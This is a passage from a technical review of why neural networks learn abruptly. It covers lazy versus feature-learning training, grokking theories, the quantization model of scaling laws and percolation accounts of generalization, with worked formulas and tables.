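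The choice of training data can also shorten a plateau that no change of optimizer would remove, as the staircase functions show. Nobody knows how often real tasks resemble any of these targets. Barak and colleagues leave open whether problems such as language processing and writing programs contain subtasks like sparse parity. If these problems do, a developer who changes the learning rate, or trains on the same examples twice, could change when an ability appears without enlarging the model or collecting new data.

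## Fixed features against learned features as the source of abrupt learning

If a network's internal features stay fixed while it trains on squared error in small steps, its training loss falls fastest at the start and never speeds up. So a plateau followed by a drop requires features that change during training. Even a model with only two weights shows the difference.

### Training with fixed features

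Near its starting weights w₀, a network's output on an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. In the lazy regime this approximation holds throughout training. The output may change a great deal, but the sensitivities in ∇f hardly change, and they act as a fixed set of features. The network can still compute a complicated function of x, although it trains like a linear model.

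Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the quantity that governs this kind of training. For two inputs x and x′, the neural tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

It measures how much a training step that raises the output on x also raises the output on x′. If r is the list of errors on all the training examples, then

dr/dt = −K r.

When K is fixed, r can be split into the eigenvectors of K, which are patterns of error, or modes, that shrink independently. A mode with eigenvalue Λ shrinks as e^(−Λt). For Λ = 1, the mode has lost 10% of its error at t = 0.105 and 90% at t = 2.3, which is 22 times as long. Modes with large eigenvalues disappear first and leave a long tail of slow ones. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that the smallest eigenvalue sets the speed of convergence.

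A network trains lazily if its weights can fit the data by moving only a little. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways to arrange this: a very wide network, large initial weights, small labels, or a large constant α that multiplies the output. With α = 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far for the same change in output, so the output's sensitivities to the weights change little. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that such a constant makes practically any model lazy if its output starts close to zero. Width makes a network lazy by spreading the change over many units. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple network with p hidden units, in which each unit moves by only about 1/√p, but together they change the output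 by a fixed amount.

### A product of two weights

The smallest network that can change its features has one input and one hidden unit, and it multiplies the input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Suppose the correct multiplier is S. The loss is ½(S − ab)², and gradient descent in small steps gives

da/dt = b(S − ab) and db/dt = a(S − ab).

Each weight sets the speed at which the other one moves. While both are small, both move slowly, and as they grow they accelerate each other. The difference a² − b² never changes, so weights that start equal stay equal. In that case a² + b² = 2ab, and the product u = ab follows

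du/dt = (a² + b²)(S − u) = 2u(S − u).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. Starting from u₀, its solution is

u(t) = S / (1 + (S/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2St)).

The factor a² + b² is this network's tangent kernel. If S = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the kernel grows a thousandfold during training, from 0.002 to 2. But if a starts at 10 and b at 0, the kernel only grows from 100 to 100.02, because b only has to reach 0.1. With the kernel nearly constant, the error decays exponentially from the first step. The same network can therefore learn the same task with or without a plateau, depending on its starting weights.

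With equal weights and a start at 0.001 of the target, the product reaches 10% of S at time 4.7 and 90% at time 9.1, in units of 1/(2S). The rise spans a factor of about 1.9 in time, compared with 22 for exponential decay. Smaller starts make it steeper, but very slowly:

| Start, as a fraction of S | Time to 10% | Time to 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−3) | 4.7 | 9.1 | 1.93 |
| 10^(−6) | 11.6 | 16.0 | 1.38 |
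| 10^(−12) | 25.4 | 29.8 | 1.17 |
| 10^(−20) | 43.9 | 48.2 | 1.10 |

The rise always takes 4.4 units of time. Starting from a smaller value only delays it, and the delay grows logarithmically as that value shrinks. The curve is steep but continuous, because a true jump would require a starting value of exactly zero, and at zero neither weight ever changes.

### Strong patterns first, weak ones later

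Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found the same equation in much larger networks. They studied deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start small in a suitable arrangement, a network with one hidden layer splits into independent copies of the two-weight model. Each copy links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and its target S is the strength s of that link in the data. Learning a link takes time roughly proportional to 1/s.

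Suppose one link has strength 3, another has strength 1, and both products start at 0.001. When the network has learned 90% of the strong link, it has learned only 3% of the weak one. Without a hidden layer, it would learn both at the same relative speed. The hidden layer therefore makes the network learn in stages, and the loss alternates between drops and plateaus. On a plateau, the weights are near a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but some nearby weights give a lower loss. These networks have no local minima worse than the global minimum, where training could get stuck permanently.

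Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 features they generated from a branching tree. They found that the logistic curves roughly matched seven links in linear networks with small random starting weights, and in networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. They warn that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix can, so its sudden improvements must come from the multiplication of its layers rather than the difficulty of the function it learns. Nam and colleagues argue that theorists should exhaust this explanation before trying more complicated ones, but accept that some phenomena may depend on nonlinearity.

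### Grokking, or generalizing long after the fit

On the plateaus of sparse parity, a network predicts its training data as badly as new data. In grokking, it fits the training data early but generalizes much later. Power and colleagues named the phenomenon in 2022, and most studies of it use modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, as with hours on a clock. The network trains on some of the p² possible sums and is tested on the rest.

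In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a fifth of the sums modulo p = 117, or about 2,700 examples. Nearly all of the models fitted the training set almost perfectly, typically within a thousand steps. The researchers kept training for a million steps because generalization can come much later.

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay as a passage from lazy training to feature learning. The network first fits the training set as well as its initial features allow, and only later replaces them with features that suit the task. They give three conditions:

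- The leading eigenvectors of the initial kernel match the labels poorly, so the initial features are bad for the task.
- The training set is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training loss and test loss fall together.
- Training starts in the lazy regime.

The main example is a two-layer network that has to learn the square of one hidden direction in D dimensions. Its initial kernel has eigenvalues of 1/D for linear functions and 2ε/D² for quadratic ones, where ε sets how strongly the hidden units respond to squares. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, linear error patterns shrink a hundred times faster than quadratic ones. The network therefore begins by fitting the labels with linear functions, which are useless for this target, and its test error rises. Later the weights turn towards the hidden direction and the test error falls. This happened under plain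 gradient descent without weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The weights grew during training, which contradicts explanations that rely on them shrinking.

If this account is right, making the network less lazy should remove the delay. Kumar and colleagues varied only the output scale α, adjusting the learning rate to match. Larger values lengthened the delay and small enough values eliminated it in the quadratic problem, modular arithmetic, handwritten digits, a one-layer transformer, and a student network that copied a teacher. Earlier researchers had produced grokking on the digits by starting with large weights, but lowering α removed the delay even with initial weights that large.

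They also varied how well the initial features suited the task, using eigenvectors of the initial kernel as labels for random inputs. With the leading eigenvector as labels, the network generalized at once. With the 70th it generalized late, and with the 100th it never did. In the quadratic problem, worse initial features led to a lower final error because they forced the network to learn better ones.

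The transformer result is the weakest part of this evidence. Kumar and colleagues recommend dividing the learning rate by α² so that early training runs at the same speed for every α. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that this rule suits plain gradient descent with squared error. The transformers used AdamW, which adapts its steps to the size of the gradients, so α barely affects the step size. Under the rule, α = 0.15 would raise the learning rate 44-fold and strengthen weight decay by the same factor. Either change speeds up generalization, regardless of how lazy the training is. When Singh and colleagues held the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed and a larger α led to earlier generalization.

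Singh and colleagues also found that the transformer's features changed throughout training, with no lazy period at the start. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) similarly describes feature learning as slow but always active. The transition in Kumar's account may therefore be gradual in practice. Lyle and colleagues give some independent support for Kumar's central idea. They could trigger grokking at any point in training by raising the learning rate relative to the size of the weights, and the learning rates that did so also made features change faster.

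### Weight decay as a rival explanation

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) attributes the delay in grokking to weight decay. It proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, training with a small weight decay λ has two phases. The weights first move almost as they would without decay, until they reach a connected set of solutions where small changes to the weights can't reduce the training loss further. After a time of about 1/λ, they begin to drift along this set towards solutions with smaller weights. The proof concerns only the weights, so it does not guarantee better generalization, but solutions with small weights often generalize better.

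In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues hid half the entries of a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3. The model soon fitted the visible entries with a matrix whose rank was too high. At about time 100, all but three of that matrix's components began to shrink, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the hidden entries.

Weight decay can delay generalization even if the features are fixed. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the correct answer is x₁. If x₂ is zero in every training example, training quickly brings w₁ close to 1, but only weight decay changes w₂. If w₂ starts at 5, the model's prediction on a test example with x₂ = 1 is initially wrong by about 5, even after w₁ has been learned. With a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.001, w₂ shrinks as 5e^(−0.001t), and the error falls below 0.1 at about t = 3,900. If the test accepts answers within 0.1, accuracy on such examples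 then jumps from 0 to 100%, thousands of time units after the model fitted its training set.

Boursier and colleagues go further and write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues' quadratic problem looks like a counterexample. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fit. Once the squared error on the training set is exactly zero, its gradient is also zero, so without weight decay the weights stop changing. The network Kumar and colleagues trained had a low but nonzero training loss, and the remaining error could still change its features.

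The two explanations can also work together. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that weight decay prevents a perfect fit. In a two-layer network without bias terms and with weight decay strength λ, a mode with kernel eigenvalue Λ keeps a fraction 2λ/(Λ + 2λ) of its target as error, if λ and Λ are in matching units. That fraction is 1% when Λ is about 200 times λ, and 67% when they are equal. So the modes that the current features represent worst keep the largest fraction of their target as error. According to the theory, this error strengthens the kernel in the directions needed for the task. Generalization then takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate.

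Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of η and λ, and those that grokked followed this rule. Transformers followed it too, although the derivation does not strictly apply to them. But the timing doesn't settle the dispute, because linear models with fixed features follow the same rule, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge. Their measurements of the kernel are better evidence. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, regular waves in the kernel, which match the structure of the task, kept strengthening after training accuracy levelled off.

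In this theory the kernel grows smoothly, but accuracy can still rise sharply if the correct option overtakes the closest wrong option on many test questions at about the same kernel strength.

### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, remove time from the problem. They add noise to gradient descent and train until the statistics of the weights stop changing, then ask how the final state depends on the amount of data, the noise or the width. In their first model, the label is z + ε(z³ − 3z), where z is the input's component along a hidden direction. The order parameter is the overlap between a single neuron's weights and that direction. The control parameter is

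u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN),

for n examples, d inputs, N hidden neurons, noise level σ², and a constant σₐ² that limits the size of the output weights.

With ε = −0.3, the most likely overlap is zero while u is below about 30.2. At that value, overlaps near +1 and −1 become as likely as zero, much as liquid and vapour are equally stable at the boiling point. Slightly above it, some neurons align with the hidden direction while the others stay near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare the aligned neurons to droplets in a vapour. More neurons align as u rises further, so the network's output changes gradually from the threshold onwards, even though each neuron's overlap jumps.

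They tested this on ensembles of 200 networks, starting with 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. For these sizes, the formula puts the threshold at a noise level of 0.18, and the networks began to learn the cubic part of the label at about that level. The onset became sharper when they enlarged the networks, inputs and datasets together, as a phase transition requires. A fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. The network can learn it from 3,000 because the linear part of the label reveals the hidden direction, as in the staircase functions.

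Rubin and colleagues' theory explains well how useful features can appear suddenly, but it explains less about the delay in grokking. The calculation replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training error and test error. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this and show separately that finite training sets restore the difference. The theory also describes only the end of training, so it can't predict how long a network takes to reach it.

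Experiments on trained transformers have not settled the order of the transition. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo p, for p up to 397, and varied the fraction of all possible sums used for training. The change in the networks' representations became sharper as p grew, and a transition fitted the data much better than a simple model of a smooth crossover. But near the threshold, the runs did not form the two distinct groups that one would expect if two solutions coexisted.

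### Larger datasets, wider networks and text seen once

A fixed kernel can also improve in steps as the amount of data grows. As Kumar and colleagues explain, the kernel needs about D^k examples to learn a polynomial of degree k in D dimensions. For D = 100, that means about 100 examples for the linear part of a target, 10,000 for the quadratic part and a million for the cubic part. When test error is plotted against the number of examples on a logarithmic axis, it falls near each of these values and changes little in between. A sudden improvement with more data is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned new features.

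Wider networks are lazier under common ways of setting the initial weights, so the theory predicts that larger models train less abruptly. In Rubin's formula, doubling the number of neurons halves u if nothing else changes, while doubling the number of examples quadruples it. This mechanism therefore cannot explain why abilities appear in larger models if only width increases. But developers usually also train larger models on more data, and some ways of scaling the initial weights and learning rates keep even very wide networks out of the lazy regime.

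Language models also see most of their training text only once. The loss on each new batch is therefore a test loss, so the model cannot fit its training data long before it generalizes. Kumar and colleagues likewise rule out grokking when training loss tracks test loss perfectly. Grokking remains possible when developers repeat text many times, for example when they fine-tune a model on a small dataset. The slow start that comes from multiplying layers together does not depend on repetition. If every step used new examples, the weights a and b would on average follow the same equations, and training and test loss would stay flat and then fall together.

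## How many separate jumps add up to a smooth loss curve

A product of two weights stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly, yet the pretraining loss of a language model falls smoothly. Both can be true if the model has many separate things to learn and learns each one abruptly at a different time. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory of scaling laws on this idea. They suppose that predicting text breaks down into skills, which they call quanta, such as recalling a fact or carrying out an algorithm, and that a model either has or lacks each skill. They also assume that the model learns the most frequently used skills first and that the frequencies follow a power law.

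### From frequencies to a power law of loss

Let a share p_k of all tokens depend on skill k, with

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

for some positive α. Suppose that each token depends on only one skill, and that lacking it always costs the same extra loss. The excess loss of a model with the first n skills is then proportional to the combined share of all the others. That sum is roughly n^(−α)/α, so the excess loss falls as n^(−α).

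Learning the nth skill removes about α/n of the remaining excess loss. With α = 0.6, the 10th skill removes about 6% and the 1,000th about 0.06%, which is too little to notice on a plot.

The number of skills a model learns, n, depends on its size, data and training time. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). If the model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a skill, it learns roughly D^(1/(α+1)) skills from a dataset of size D, and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The same exponent applies to training steps if the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency.

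Michaud and colleagues tested this on multitask sparse parity, a mixture of 500 sparse parity tasks. In each input, one of 500 control bits is on and indicates which parity to compute. The other 100 bits are random, and each parity depends on its own set of three of them. The frequencies of the tasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. In small networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each parity stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss over all the parities fell smoothly.

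The measured exponents differed from the predictions. The loss fell with training steps with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. One reason is that the number of steps needed to learn a parity grew only as p_k^(−0.81), so the network learned rare parities sooner than expected. But this raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The finite list of parities probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, because the loss falls faster than a power law as the network nears the end of the list.

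### The first evidence from language models

Michaud and colleagues also measured the loss of Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI on about 10 million tokens. Across the six smallest models, the average loss fell as N^(−0.083). The seventh, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit this trend, so they left it out of the estimate.

The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. A sharp drop could also be noise, since they had only one training run per size. Calling a token polygenic can explain almost any gradual curve, so gradual curves are not evidence for discrete skills.

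To look for the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and confidently. They grouped tokens whose losses had similar gradients, assuming that such tokens rely on the same internal mechanisms. Many of the groups made sense, including one made up of tokens that continue number sequences.

If skill frequencies explain the scaling law, the size of these groups should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured 1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Their method gave about 1.1 for the parities, where the true exponent is 1.4. Errors of this size matter greatly because a model needs about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its excess loss if α = 0.083, but only 18 times as many if α = 0.24.

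### Parities as independent skills

The quantization model simply assumes that skills arrive abruptly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the abruptness from training. They represent skill k by a function g_k, which equals the parity (+1 or −1) when control bit k is on, and zero otherwise. Since only one control bit is on at a time, the product of two different skill functions is always zero, which makes them orthogonal. The target is S·(g₁ + g₂ + …), and the model is

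f = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + …

The squared-error loss is then

½·[p₁(S − a₁b₁)² + p₂(S − a₂b₂)² + …].

No term contains the weights of two different skills, so each pair of weights trains as if the others did not exist. The strength of a skill, a_k·b_k, follows the logistic curve of the two-weight network, at a speed proportional to the skill's frequency p_k. If all skills start at the same strength, they all follow the same curve, stretched in time by 1/p_k. The onset of skill k, say the moment it reaches 5% of its final strength, is therefore proportional to k^(α+1). For five skills and α = 0.6:

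| Skill | Share of examples | Onset, relative to skill 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 |
| 5 | 5% | 13.1 |

For a long list of skills, the elapsed training time T grows by a fraction of about (α+1)/k from the onset of the kth skill to the next, while the remaining loss shrinks by a fraction of about α/k. The ratio of these fractions is α/(α+1) at every k, so the loss falls as T^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 0.6 the exponent is −0.375, and doubling the training time lowers the loss by 23%.

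Only the first few steps of this curve are visible, because the later ones overlap. If every skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength, skill 1 reaches 90% well before skill 2 reaches 10%. But by the time skill 10 reaches 90%, skills 11 to 15 have all passed 10%.

Nam and colleagues also derived exponents for the other resources. They define compute as C = N·T, which is best used by training just long enough for the model to learn as many skills as it can hold. That requires T to grow as N^(α+1), and hence C as N^(α+2). The last two columns below set α to 0.076, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured for parameters in language models, and compare the results with their other measurements.

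| Limiting resource | Exponent | α = 0.6 | α = 0.076 | Kaplan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | 0.600 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Training time | α/(α+1) | 0.375 | 0.071 | |
| Data | α/(α+1) | 0.375 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Compute | α/(α+2) | 0.231 | 0.037 | 0.050 |

The quantization model predicts exponents of about the right size but in the wrong order. Its loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters, while Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes the Domino model instead, in which the nth skill is learned at a time proportional to n if the optimizer adapts its step sizes. Loss then falls equally fast with steps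 and with parameters, which seems closer to published results.

### Predicting five skills from one

A real network has to find the secret bits, whereas the solvable model has the parity functions built in. Nam and colleagues corrected for this with one constant per resource, fitted to a two-layer network trained on a single parity of 3 bits out of 32. The network learned 22 times more slowly than the model and needed about 800 examples and 4 hidden neurons to learn the parity.

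Predictions made with the same constants captured when each skill emerged in networks trained on five parities with α = 0.6, as training time, data or network width increased. For example, a dataset needs about 1,350 examples in total to contain 800 of skill 1, but about 17,700 to contain 800 of skill 5.

The shapes of the curves matched the predictions less well. The networks took longer than predicted to perfect a skill, because several neurons contribute to it and some learn slowly. With more data, skills appeared more abruptly than predicted. Nam and colleagues suspect that the network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise. Results also varied a lot between narrow networks, some of which learned a rare skill in place of a more common one.

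In a small transformer trained with α = 0.9, the onset of skill k grew as k^1.9, as the theory predicts. This experiment tested the theory only for training time.

### What the theorist puts in by hand

The task suited the theory very well because Nam and colleagues knew the complete list of skills in advance, chose their frequencies, and made every input depend on exactly one skill. All the parities were equally hard, which matters because frequency determines the order of learning only among skills of similar difficulty. A 3-bit parity among 32 bits takes roughly 32 times as many examples as a 2-bit one, according to the estimates for online training on a single parity. A 2-bit parity could therefore be 32 times rarer and still be learned at about the same time.

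The most important assumption is that skills are independent. In the staircase functions, by contrast, each bit the network finds makes the next one easier to find. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the quantization hypothesis for leaving such dependencies largely unexplored, and Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that a hierarchy of skills might be more realistic. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A rare skill may then be learned late because it depends on another skill the model has not yet learned, and more examples of the rare skill would not help much.

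Skills in a real network share the same weights, even when no skill depends on another. In *Position*, Nam and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a proof, that the independent model still works because the onsets are far apart, so the weights useful for rarer skills barely move while the network is learning a more common one.

### Networks that have to find the skills

In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for a different task. The label is a sum of many functions, each depending on its own hidden direction in the input. The strength of the k-th function falls as k^(−β), with β above ½. All the functions have an information exponent above 2, so each would cause a long plateau by itself. The student is a two-layer network with small random initial weights, and online gradient descent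 trains both layers together.

Ren and colleagues showed that neurons hardly interfere with one another, even though none is assigned a direction in advance and several could move toward the same one. While their weights are small, neurons have almost no effect on one another. Once a neuron has matched a direction, that direction no longer contributes to the error, so it stops attracting other neurons. Direction k is learned at a time proportional to k^β, up to logarithmic factors, and as the number of inputs grows, the jump becomes shorter relative to the wait before it. The total loss falls as a power of time until the student's width limits it.

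In this model, the exponent also depends on how training is set up. With β = 0.8, learning direction k reduces the loss by an amount proportional to k^(−1.6), the same as for skill k in the parity model with α = 0.6. But direction 5 takes only 3.6 times as long to learn as direction 1, and the loss falls as t^(−0.75). This is because the speed of learning depends on a direction's strength, while the drop in loss depends on the square of its strength. If the learning rate is instead matched to the number of examples available, the loss falls as the number of examples to the power −0.375, as in the parity model.

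Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, studied how well any method could learn similar sums of functions from a fixed dataset. They proved that the k-th direction becomes detectable at about k^(2β)·d examples, where d is the number of inputs. For β = 0.8, direction 5 again needs about 13 times as many examples as direction 1, and the best possible error again falls with an exponent of 0.375. In this setting, the order and spacing of the skills depend on the information in the data, not on a particular optimizer.

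A fairly simple algorithm achieves this rate. It builds a matrix from the inputs, weighting each example by a function of its label, and looks for eigenvalues that stand apart from the rest. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 20 hidden directions, these eigenvalues separated from the rest one after another as the dataset grew. A two-layer network also reaches the optimal rate if this algorithm supplies its first layer, but people don't normally train networks this way.

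Efficient algorithms need more data for some functions. If the functions in the sum have no correlation with z² − 1, where z is the input's component along the hidden direction, the best efficient method of its kind typically needs about k^(4β)·d examples to detect direction k. When β = 0.8, direction 5 then needs about 170 times as much data as direction 1. The exponent of the error also falls by half. Defilippis and colleagues expect that unlimited computing time would remove this penalty.

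These proofs cover a number of hidden directions that is small compared with the number of inputs. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, let the two grow in proportion, using a cavity argument that is not rigorous. For an ideal student that knows everything about the teacher except its hidden weights, feature k becomes learnable when

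(n/d)·v_k² / (Δ + ε)

exceeds a fixed threshold. Here n is the number of examples, v_k the strength of the feature, Δ the variance of the label noise and ε the student's current error. The features that the student has not yet learned thus act as extra noise.

At the threshold, the overlap with the feature jumps from zero to a clearly positive value, so the transition is discontinuous. Whether this jump occurs depends on the teacher's activation function. In a problem with one feature, Nguyen and Barbier find a continuous transition for |z| and no transition for ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

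With β = 0.8, the error falls as n^(−0.375) while the student is still learning features. Once it has learned them all, more data only refines them, and the error falls as 1/n. Nguyen and Barbier point out that the quantization model assumes discrete skills learned in order of importance, whereas they derive these properties from their model. Their simulations matched the predicted overlaps and errors, but started with the learnable features already in place, so they did not test how many features are learnable.

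In their experiments with ordinary training, students whose width was close to the number of learnable features came close to the predicted exponents. Wider students did worse because they fitted features the data could not determine. A larger model therefore gains skills only if the dataset contains enough information about them.

All three results assume that the target is a sum of separate parts whose strengths follow a power law, and that the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. Depth can also keep the overall error from falling smoothly. Nguyen and Barbier predict that, with a second hidden layer, the student learns nothing until the dataset reaches a certain size, and then learns the whole first layer and the strongest features of the second in a single jump. If many skills share a prerequisite, they can all be learned at once, causing a sudden drop in the overall error.

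### Steps in the loss of single tokens

The best evidence from language models comes from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026). They ran more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. They tracked the loss on individual tokens of held-out text and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. For many tokens, the loss stayed flat, dropped fairly quickly and then levelled off again. In the examples they compared across three runs with different random seeds, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

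The times of these drops roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer later. Wang and colleagues used this distribution and one average shape for the drops to reconstruct how fast the total loss fell with training steps, data and model size. They also gave more weight to text whose tokens the model was about to learn, and the loss then fell 11% faster.

In the parity model, a skill that starts 13 times later also takes 13 times longer to rise. But when Wang and colleagues shifted their curves to line up, without stretching them, early and late drops had nearly the same shape. Tokens may be a poor stand-in for skills, or skills in language models may not all follow one curve stretched by frequency.

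Polygenic tokens need a finer analysis. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the change in each example's loss into contributions from different directions in weight space. They tested this on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed only which digit of the answer the model was predicting. Grouping them by the split curves also revealed a set of examples that required carrying. However, they define the start of a breakthrough as the moment when improvement accelerates most, and every curve has such a moment. The method is therefore better at finding related examples than at proving that a change was abrupt.

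### Why neither observation refutes the other

The parity model shows that total loss can fall smoothly while individual skills improve suddenly, so a sudden gain on one task can be consistent with the scaling law.

Other theories also predict the power law, so it is not evidence for discrete skills either. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the exponent for data from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable parameters and no list of skills, and it closely matched the measured scaling of language models on two datasets. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they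 concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

The theory explains why scores on some benchmarks jump and others don't. A task should improve abruptly if it depends on one skill or on several with similar frequencies, and gradually if it depends on skills with very different frequencies, even if the model learns each skill suddenly.

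## Percolation models of when a network begins to generalize

In the quantization model, a network learns each skill only from examples of that skill, but examples can also support one another. Someone who has read that lawyers argue, that judges argue and that judges sneeze can guess that lawyers sneeze without having read it. Percolation theory studies how small clusters join into a large one as the links between them multiply. Researchers can use it to estimate how much text a learner needs before it can make most guesses of this kind.

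### One link for every pair seen

The training text can be represented as a graph with two kinds of node: entities such as "lawyer" and properties such as "sneezes". A link joins an entity to a property once the text has paired them. The guess that a lawyer sneezes relies on a path from "lawyer" through "argues" and "judge" to "sneezes".

Suppose there are E entities and K properties, and the text so far has covered a random fraction p of the E·K possible pairs. Follow a link from an entity to a property. That property has links to about pE other entities, and each of those has links to about pK further properties. Every two steps therefore multiply the number of branches by p²EK. If this product is below 1, the branches die out and the graph consists of small clusters. If it is above 1, they keep multiplying until they reach a sizeable part of the graph. The percolation threshold is the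 point where the product equals 1:

p_c = 1/√(EK).

Lubana and colleagues use this threshold to predict when a network starts to generalize. In their main experiment, each class of words has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the threshold is about 0.0025, or about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs. At that point an entity has 4.5 links on average, and 80% of the properties have no links.

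Two equations give the size of the large cluster. If x is the share of entities inside it and y the share of properties, then in a very large graph

x = 1 − e^(−pK·y) and y = 1 − e^(−pE·x),

because a node stays outside only if all its neighbours do. With 20 properties per entity, as in the experiment, the solutions are:

| Links, relative to the threshold | Share of pairs seen (E = 90, K = 1,800) | Entities in the large cluster | Properties in it | Pairs joined by a path |
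|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 0.27% | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 100% | 89% | 89% |

A text that covers 1 in 40 pairs thus connects almost 9 in 10. The large cluster grows from zero without a jump, so the transition is continuous. The share of connected pairs grows even more slowly at first, because it is the product of two shares that are both still small.

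If training adds links at a steady rate, it reaches the threshold after a time proportional to √(EK). Doubling the number of properties should therefore delay generalization by a factor of about 1.4. The same doubling would double the training time for a learner that had to see every pair.

### An artificial language learned in three phases

Lubana and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer. They generated sentences from a fixed grammar and filled them with made-up words for 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. An entity can only have properties from its own class, and the training sentences use only 15% of the allowed entity-property pairs. The network saw new sentences at every training step. It had to write a valid sentence freely in 80% of the examples, put scrambled words in order in 10%, and build a sentence from given words in the other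 10%.

It learned the language in three phases:

- After about 100 training steps, it began to write grammatical sentences.
- Around step 1,000, it suddenly learned which subjects and objects go with which verbs. Shortly afterwards it also improved at unscrambling and at building sentences from given words.
- Around step 10,000, it began to learn which describing words suit which entities. Accuracy on these descriptive constraints had stayed slightly above the 10% one would get by guessing among ten classes. It then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, to 30–35%.

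The loss on the individual tasks also fell at these points, so a strict scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation.

Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorized pairs could account for an accuracy of only 15 to 20% at the start of the third phase. They take the later rise as evidence that the network infers pairs it has never seen. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because accuracy is measured on sentences the network generates. A network that mostly repeated pairs from its training data could score well without inferring anything. Scoring only pairs that never occur in training would be a stronger test.

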